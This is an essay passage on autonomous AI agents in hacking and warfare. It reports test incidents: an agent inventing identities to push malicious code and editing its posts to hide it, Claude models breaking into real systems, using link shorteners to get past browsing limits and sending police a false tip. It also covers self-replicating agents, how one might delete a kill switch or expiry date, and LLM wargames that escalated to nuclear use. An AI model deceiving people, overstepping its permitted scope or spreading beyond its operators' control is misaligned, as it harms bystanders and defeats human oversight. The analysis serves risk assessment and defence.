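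There is some evidence of restraint. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its analysis, told Fortune that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. However, this restraint covered only obviously destructive commands. The volume of activity caused the outage on 4 July, and there is no sign that any agent intended it.

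OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that the instructions and software it uses in its Codex product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. This is less reassuring for military use than for ordinary customers, because an armed force that wants a hacking agent would remove many of these safeguards.

### The UK test

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident, which it describes in its *Incident Report*. The institute had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in 122 runs with seven models. Staff had deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

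In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

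The institute had set the goal, which didn't require deceiving anyone. But the instructions didn't forbid deception, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. These mistakes explain only part of what happened, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute shut down every run within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. The activity had continued since 25 July because nobody was watching the runs live. The most important human judgment came from the maintainer, who had no part in the test and didn't know about it.

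Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do the same elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

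Mythos 5 may have believed that the people it was deceiving were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this by replaying the scenario in a simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

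This makes a sincere mistake a weak explanation but doesn't rule it out. The replays were simulations, and a model that suspected this may have ignored the statement that the target was real. Researchers can't settle the question without letting a model attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because the agent's beliefs don't change the harm to bystanders.

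### Smaller trespasses

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four similar incidents in Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. This was more excusable than the behaviour in the UK test, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

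Anthropic had logs of all this but took months to notice. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January 2026 incident that came to light only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. No person could read that many, so even the investigation afterward depended on software to choose the evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious conduct that also occurred outside hacking tests. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude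 Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam.

People had set the tasks in these cases, but nobody approved the individual form or workaround. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than the earlier break-ins. These cases may still be a better guide to everyday use, because the agents overstepped without being given an impossible hacking task. In most of them, Claude hit a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

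### What capability tests measure

The usual test of an agent's skill is a cyber range, a simulated network that it must break into step by step. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, in May 2026 Claude Mythos completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges in six of ten attempts and became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

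Models have improved since then, including those that anyone can download and run without a company's filters. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) measures how far these downloadable models trail the best closed ones. If that gap holds, they will match the public models of July 2026 in early 2027. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of one such model. This seems to have reduced the model's improvement without preventing it, since its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%.

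High scores on a cyber range may overstate what an agent could do against a defended network. When the UK institute published its first Mythos results in April 2026, it cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Hugging Face case provides some evidence from a defended network, since the agents got deep into a real company's systems before its defenders stopped them. But the agents were easy to notice, and Hugging Face found them within days. Staying hidden in a network for a year, as a spy might need to, is much harder, and no public test measures whether an agent can do it.

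Ranges also don't usually measure an agent's judgment about side effects. An agent scores by capturing the flag and loses no points for crashing a service along the way, as OpenAI's agents did on 4 July. That judgment may matter more to a military commander than the success rate, because the server an agent crashes could belong to a hospital.

UK AISI has begun to test separately whether agents stay within bounds. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model attacked out-of-scope targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. UK AISI also reports that in replays of the July incident, Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, although they more often mentioned that they were being tested. More skilled models are therefore not reliably more or less restrained.

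### Defence at the same speed

Defenders also use agents, which worked well in the Hugging Face case. The company first noticed the intrusion through a language model that was sorting its security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents, meanwhile, were running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a model of their own ready before an attack, but it does not conclude that filters are a bad idea.

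Software can also block an agent's action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm does little harm in a test because staff can restart the task, but one on a hospital network might cut off access to patient records.

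Patching involves a similar trade-off. AI now finds flaws quickly, and organisations are racing to fix them before attackers use them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency that month to such patching. Several large companies had outages in the same week, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

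Installing a patch without full testing can be the right decision. Suppose testing takes three days, attackers have a 1% chance of using the flaw in that time, and a break-in would cost $10 million. Waiting then costs $100,000 on average. If the untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million outage, installing it immediately costs $50,000 on average, half as much as waiting. If attackers' agents raise the chance of a break-in to 3%, waiting costs $300,000 on average, six times as much as installing immediately. An organisation that installs 100 such patches without full testing should expect about five outages, even if no one attacks it.

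## Can an autonomous cyber weapon be contained and recalled?

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute could stop their agents in July 2026, once they understood what was happening, because the two organizations controlled the computers the agents ran on. An armed force that sends an agent into an enemy's network may not control the computers the agent runs on. In that case, the force can recall the agent only by sending a message that the agent receives and obeys. If the agent has copied itself, every copy must receive and obey the message.

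### A drone and a cyber agent compared

| Property | Attack drone | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and ammunition | Limited power and usually one warhead | Runs on other people's computers and electricity, and can reuse an attack until someone fixes the flaw |
| Reach | Up to 40 km for a Molniya | Any vulnerable computer it can reach over a network |
| Copying | A factory has to build each one | Can install a working copy in about an hour, in tests |
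| Visibility | People and radar can detect it | Hides in ordinary traffic, though large file transfers can give it away |
| Attribution | Wreckage, parts and flight path | Logs and code, which an attacker can erase or fake |
| Ways to stop it | Shoot it down, or wait for its power to run out | Fix the flaw, disconnect the computer and erase every copy |

If all other controls fail, a drone's physical limits still restrict the harm it can do. A drone that has lost its link and picked the wrong target will eventually run out of power, and it has only one warhead. A cyber agent doesn't have these limits, so it can use the same flaw against a thousand computers and keep running on other people's machines for as long as they have power.

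A software attack has other limits. Unlike an explosion, it works only on systems with the right flaw, and an update can remove that flaw. An agent cannot reach a computer with no network connection unless someone carries the code to it, for example on a flash drive. Many industrial plants also have mechanical protection, such as relief valves that open under pressure whatever the control software does. An agent built on a large language model also needs a powerful computer to run, unlike older malicious software.

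### Code that spread too far

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *37 years ago this week, the Morris worm infected 10%* (2025), he meant it to gauge the size of the internet, but a programming error made it disruptive. GAO (1989) reported that it infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers then connected, copying itself repeatedly until it clogged them. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread harm.

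Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers planned for the risk of uncontrolled spread. An infected flash drive could pass the worm to only three computers, and later versions were set to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. But by the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Symantec, a security company, traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran.

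Stuxnet's stop date was then still almost 21 months away. The harm stayed low instead because the sabotage code acted only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so most infected computers were not damaged. Stuxnet infected over 16 times as many computers as the Morris worm but did far less harm to most of them.

NotPetya, in 2017, had no comparable restraint. Western governments attribute it to Russia's military, which was attacking Ukraine. It made data unreadable on the computers it infected, including those of multinational companies and of Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, put the damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at more than $14 billion. Each program was only a few hundred kilobytes, and neither could adapt to what it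 found.

### What planning would add

A worm stops spreading when it runs out of computers with the flaws its author knew about. An agent that can plan could look for new flaws, change its approach when defenders block it, and work out which computer in a network matters most. It could also combine several small flaws, so it would depend less on the rare flaws that open millions of computers at once. Planning would not let it enter a disconnected computer or hold a mechanical valve shut.

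*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spread in this way by instructing each one to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own files, so it copied a downloadable model instead, and succeeded in 81%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

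These servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences and the expensive chips the model needs, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The largest model they copied was about 119 gigabytes, hundreds of thousands of times the size of NotPetya. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both powerful enough and easy enough to break into.

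A rough formula shows why that obstacle matters:

new copies per copy = suitable servers found per day × share of break-ins that succeed × days until defenders remove the copy.

The number of copies grows if each one produces more than one new copy on average, and they eventually die out if each produces fewer than one. Suppose each copy finds one suitable server a day, succeeds in a third of its break-in attempts, and survives for 10 days, the median time companies take to detect an intruder according to a figure Air and colleagues cite. Each copy then produces 3.3 more, and the fifth generation has about 400 copies. If defenders remove each copy within 2 days, it produces only 0.7. If suitable servers are so rare that a copy finds one a month, it produces 0.1 even when it survives for 10 days.

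Defenders can therefore stop an agent from spreading by removing copies faster than the copies can replace themselves, even if they can't catch every copy at once. But the agent could still do serious damage before it dies out, and it might find a new flaw that pushes the number back above 1. Air and colleagues did not test how quickly an agent finds suitable servers on the open internet, so nobody can put a realistic value into the formula yet.

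### The case for a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar argue that military cyber agents are a credible path to catastrophe, even without superhuman AI. They say states have reason to aim such agents at critical infrastructure, because threatening to cut off an enemy's electricity, water or fuel is a powerful means of coercion.

Some states may also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates without human input if an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off from cyberspace. The name comes from nuclear deterrence. Dubber and Lazar think the idea would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

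They expect both motives to create an arms race in which states field agents as soon as they can, without fully testing them. The owners could then lose control of an agent that copies itself. The agent might also split its model across many computers and keep spare pieces, so that the remaining computers could replace whatever defenders removed. A rogue drone is more like an industrial accident, in their view, because it depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance. With a dispersed agent, defenders could never be certain they had found every piece.

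All of these steps are claims about what could happen, and the conclusion is only that the path is credible. Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025 that there was "no public evidence" that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They also wrote that AI tools could already do the earlier stages of an attack nearly independently, but that no system could reliably choose and carry out the final action, such as deciding which server to wipe and when.

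Evidence from 2026 makes that link look stronger. Early in the year, according to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report still found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out such a sequence against Hugging Face without anyone directing them. They also chose their own final actions, but did so badly, since most of them already had the data they were seeking. The main weakness now seems to be judgment more than ability. This makes containment more urgent, because an agent that completes the wrong attack is more dangerous than one that stops partway through.

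Network data follows published formats and carries labels that software can read, so Dubber and Lazar expect agents to be less fragile in networks than drones are on a battlefield. But the labels don't show whether a server runs an office calendar or a dialysis ward, so an agent has to infer that and can be wrong.

There is also some support for the prediction about early fielding. Just Security points out that a US memo on private companies running cyber operations for the government does not rule out AI agents, though this doesn't show that any have been deployed. The closest public case of state use is probably still the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese group, in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

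### Where the argument is weaker

The best reason to doubt the scenario is that the agent would need powerful hardware. Dubber and Lazar reply that it could install the full model only on powerful computers that nobody is using, and put tiny programs elsewhere. They add that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time. Splitting the agent up this way would make it harder to detect, but the whole network would then depend on a few powerful computers. Defenders who found those computers could disable the network without finding every tiny program.

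They might not disable it for long. In some tests by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first computer, and a leftover program could do the same. The hardware is also getting easier to obtain. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so an agent with stolen money might not need to break into a server. Splitting one model across distant computers is harder, and Dubber and Lazar concede that slow, unreliable connections would limit how well it works.

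Defenders have AI too, and they have the advantage that they can inspect and disconnect their own networks. AI helped Hugging Face against its intruders, but a small water company may have neither the software nor anyone to run it. Few tests have measured how an agent would do against skilled defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) call for tests against active opponents because simpler tests have become too easy for agents, but such tests are costly and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

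States would also usually rather keep quiet access to an enemy's systems than destroy them. An agent that reads an enemy's messages can be useful for years, while one that blacks out a city reveals itself immediately. The dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy believes in it, but a state that proves it can cause a blackout also shows the enemy which flaws to fix. Dubber and Lazar explain that cyber arms control is hard to verify because disclosing an attack ruins it, but they don't consider how this affects the dead hand. A state could still announce that it had a dead hand without giving details, and a cautious enemy might believe it.

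The preference for spying makes deliberate destruction less likely but does little to prevent a loss of control. A spying agent may have to survive for months while hardly contacting its owners, because any message could expose it. Copying itself is a good way to survive, but its owners would be slow to learn that it had spread too far.

People can often repair the damage from an autonomous cyber weapon. Computer staff can restore a wiped office computer from a backup if the weapon couldn't reach the backup. Industrial controllers take longer because engineers may have to reprogram them one at a time, and a long winter blackout could kill people before the power came back. Dubber and Lazar describe a plausible route to a large outage, but they don't estimate how long it would last or how many people it would kill, so it is hard to tell whether it would be a catastrophe or a short, expensive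 disruption.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That dollar threshold is about seven times the combined losses from WannaCry and NotPetya.

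On average, participants gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 12%. More participants (26.8%) named this category among their top three concerns than named any other.

Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The 95% confidence interval around the 21% average, 15.1% to 27.5%, measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. Participants could have produced that average if nearly all of them answered about 21%, or if three quarters answered 5% and the rest answered 69%.

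Neither percentage is an estimate for a runaway cyber agent, because the category covers people who deliberately use AI for any kind of weapon, including biological ones, or for ordinary malware. A runaway agent fits better under "dangerous capabilities", which received 21.5% but also includes many other risks, such as AI that manipulates people. The sample probably leans towards concern, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But the participants answered before the break-ins of July 2026, which might have raised their estimates.

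### Expiry dates, narrow targets and manual controls

An expiry date limits how long software can run, much as a battery limits a physical weapon. Stuxnet's expiry date came too late to prevent most of its spread. A limit of days instead of years would have contained it better, but would also have given the operation less time. An AI agent may be able to edit its own software and delete the date. Engineers could put the date in a separate program that the agent has no permission to change, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers might get that permission.

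A stricter design would make the agent shut down unless it regularly received a fresh signal from its owners. A state that wants automatic retaliation can't use this safeguard, because a dead hand has to attack when it loses contact. The signals could also help an enemy find the agent.

A kill switch stops the agent on command, so it doesn't need constant signals. WannaCry contained one, and an outside researcher slowed the worm's spread by triggering it. An armed force might not want a kill switch in its own weapon because an outsider could trigger that one too. Designers could make the command hard to forge by requiring a secret key, but the command would still have to reach every copy, and it would fail on any copy that had removed the switch.

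Limits on targets have the best record because of Stuxnet. They are most reliable when set as a fixed condition that the agent cannot reinterpret, such as one type of controller in one arrangement. But attackers who can describe their target that precisely have less need for an agent that plans, and a fixed condition would remove much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. The agent could also still spread to systems it isn't allowed to damage.

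Dubber and Lazar also recommend counter-proliferation, which means keeping such agents out of other hands. They want governments not to give them to proxy groups, and researchers to weigh the risks before publishing models or code. Their worry has a precedent in the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, one of which was used in both WannaCry and NotPetya. But secrecy may not last long, in which case counter-proliferation would mainly give defenders more time. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has models with hacking abilities similar to those of the leading American ones, or will have them in slightly less than a year.

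*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the European Union use that time for real-time monitoring and AI defences. In the formula above, monitoring would shorten the time until defenders remove a copy. Defenders can probably change that number most quickly, since they have little influence over how well an attacker's model works.

The other defences are much older. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate parts, so that an agent in a water company's office computers cannot reach the pumps. They also recommend manual controls and offline copies of important records. They acknowledge that operators often neglect this long-standing advice, partly because of the cost. Staff also need regular practice with the manual controls. But these measures work whatever flaw the agent has found, and they also help against criminals and ordinary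 breakdowns. A water company whose staff can run the pumps by hand can restore supply without first finding every copy of the agent.

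## Do autonomous systems make war more likely or harder to stop?

Hand-operated pumps limit the damage after an attack. Whether autonomous systems make attacks more likely depends largely on how opponents react to them, and those reactions cannot be measured on a test range.

Critics argue that autonomous systems could make war more likely or harder to stop in three ways. Leaders may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk. Opposing machines may escalate a clash faster than anyone can intervene. And enemies may find it harder to judge the intentions of a government that delegates decisions to machines. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

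### When no soldiers are at risk

Governments lose support at home when their soldiers die, so a leader who can attack without risking soldiers has one less reason to hold back. The best evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and it would probably have attacked less often if each strike had put a pilot or a commando team in danger. But nobody can test this, and some of the strikes might have gone ahead with cruise missiles instead.

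People controlled those drones, so the effect doesn't depend on autonomy. Autonomy mainly adds scale, because a campaign that needs a pilot for every drone is limited by the number of pilots. The effect is probably largest for small strikes on weak opponents. Russia sent well over 100,000 soldiers into Ukraine in 2022, so the prospect of casualties doesn't reliably prevent a large war.

Losing machines instead of soldiers could also make a war harder to end. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre suggested that, politically, people will probably have to suffer and die before wars end. If he is right, a war that starts with drones fighting drones may go on until it harms people. But a government that is running out of money and drone factories also has a reason to negotiate.

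### Two defensive rules that feed each other

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other before people can stop them. Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, keep drones and missile batteries on opposite sides of a narrow strait. A navigation fault sends one Red drone over to Blue's side.

1. Blue's software classifies the drone as a threat and jams it.
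2. Red's software has a rule that jamming usually comes before an attack, so it sends more drones to protect the first.
3. Blue's software detects a formation approaching and fires missiles at it.
4. Red's software traces the missiles to their launcher and strikes it, killing the crew.

Every rule here was defensive and worked as its programmers intended. Blue soldiers died even though nobody on either side decided to start a fight.

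A simple model shows when such a clash grows. If Blue answers each unit of Red's force with b units of its own, and Red answers each unit of Blue's with r, then after n exchanges

size of the clash = size of the first incident × (b × r)ⁿ.

The clash grows if b × r is more than 1 and dies out if it is less. The table assumes each exchange takes 20 seconds, so nine fit into the 3 minutes a supervisor needed to stop a weapon in the earlier example.

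| Blue's response (b) | Red's response (r) | Growth per exchange (b × r) | Size after 3 minutes, if the first incident is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | about 1,480 |

Blue's software is the same in every row. Blue could test it thoroughly and still not know whether it was safe, because its safety also depends on a number in Red's software that Red keeps secret and can change overnight. Speed also matters greatly in the model. If officers stopped the worst of these clashes after one minute, it would grow about 11-fold instead of 1,480-fold.

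Real clashes would have limits that the formula leaves out. Launchers run out of missiles, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cross 60 kilometres of water, which gives people time to call each other. A flash war is most plausible where the weapons are already within range of each other, or in computer networks, where distance hardly matters. The public record contains no clear case of two opposing military systems escalating this way. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how often real response rules would multiply to more than 1.

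Scholars in both China and the United States take seriously the possibility that combat could become too fast for humans to control. Chinese writers call this point a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar" (CNAS 2021). CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that competitive pressure could lead governments to hand control to autonomous systems despite this risk, and that people might then struggle to end the war.

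### What the stock market has that enemies lack

The usual analogy is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and US share prices plunged within minutes before recovering most of the loss. During the plunge, an automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon after. Regulators later added circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania thinks circuit breakers are a promising approach for military AI.

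The stock-market analogy explains how a crisis starts better than how it stops. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that markets have. An exchange can halt all trading at once, so no trader loses by pausing first, but a country that pauses alone may lose its launchers to the other side's next salvo. The exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

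One country can still install a circuit breaker on its own. Blue could let its software make, say, ten automatic launches and then require an officer to approve any more. In the formula, b drops to zero at that point, which ends the automatic exchange regardless of Red's rule. Blue still has to absorb whatever Red has already launched, so such a limit is much easier to adopt for a country that can survive a salvo. An enemy that learned the limit could also send eleven decoys before its real attack. A shared limit would avoid some of these problems, but both sides would have to agree on it and trust each other to keep it.

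### Reading an opponent who has delegated

Governments in a crisis try to signal how far they are prepared to go, for example by moving a warship closer or turning it round. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, ran to study what happens to such signals when both sides have AI and autonomous forces.

In the game, the human players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although opponents might not treat a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent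 wants to de-escalate. The exercise was exploratory, so it can reveal a possible problem but not how likely that problem is.

Using autonomy as a signal is risky because the other side can't see how much autonomy a system has. A drone looks the same whether its owner has authorised it to attack or only to watch, whereas a warship turning round is visible on radar. Military strength is also hard to judge when it depends on software. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a concern that AI could change how states perceive the balance of power, and that misperceptions could then cause escalation.

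An accident is also hard to distinguish from an ordered attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries warned about an AI system launching a military cyber operation or interfering with a nuclear command network. The other government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. An explanation that the software had acted by itself could be true, as it was at Hugging Face, but an attacker would say the same thing, and would be more believable if real accidents happened more often.

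### Language models as heads of state

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of one language model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from messages and trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran the simulations with five models and three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and no crisis.

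All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario began without a crisis. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. One of the five lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

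At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

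Payne's game also tested whether players could recognise an accident. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the player responsible was told. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and opponents could not distinguish them from deliberate escalation. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser attacks or threats by GPT-5.2 into all-out war the other two times.

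The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the game's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Conceding therefore usually meant losing territory, and the victory conditions did not penalize civilian deaths. A human playing to win might also have used nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions and found a very different result. Eight models answered 9,514 questions five times each, and chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about crises. The two results are partly compatible, because an average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it, so repetition could account for about half of Payne's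 figure. The rules of the game and the choice of models probably explain much of the rest.

More worryingly, Jensen and colleagues found that the models were inconsistent. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, so two officers asking the same model the same question could get very different advice. The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31%) than when advising the United States (10%), although some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

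### What role-play can say about real decisions

These simulations are weak evidence of what human leaders would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another such study, explicitly makes no claim that models mirror people or states. Payne and Jensen's team had no human players for comparison, but Solopova, Skorik and colleagues did in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). They gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

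A model's choices can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised the English rate to 93%. Five other models recommended a launch most of the time in every language. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, included an instruction to win, and did not mention civilians, so these rates are not estimates of what the models would advise in a real crisis.

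The simulations are more useful as evidence about AI advisers. They suggest that a model consulted in a crisis may give different advice depending on the wording, the deadline or the run, and automation bias may lead officers to follow it anyway. The simulations provide almost no evidence about flash wars between weapons, because those would come from fast, fixed rules. To study flash wars, researchers would need to connect the real response rules of two opposing forces, which neither side is likely to share.

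### The case that autonomy prevents wars

Supporters of autonomy can point to a crisis in which the lack of a crew probably helped prevent escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to retaliate but called off the strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would have been much harder if an American crew had died.

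The same incident also supports the critics. An Iranian commander said his forces had held their fire against a crewed US aircraft flying nearby. If that is true, the lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot, as well as making the United States less willing to respond. This fits RAND's suggestion that crewed forces deter better. Uncrewed forces may therefore lead to more small incidents, each less likely to become a war. Whether that makes war less likely overall depends on how many more incidents there are.

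Autonomy can also give commanders more time to decide whether to fire. A commander who fears losing every drone and launcher in a surprise attack has a reason to fire first. If some of those weapons could survive the attack and fight without headquarters, the commander could wait and find out what was happening. This works only if the weapons are hard to destroy, and an autonomous drone parked in the open at a known airfield is as tempting a target as any other.

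Reliable automatic defence has a similar effect. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners, using defences supervised by people, shot down nearly all of them, and Israel responded with a limited strike. Many other things influenced that decision, including pressure from the United States. But a government has more freedom to respond mildly when few of its people have been killed, and an attacker who expects to fail may not attack.

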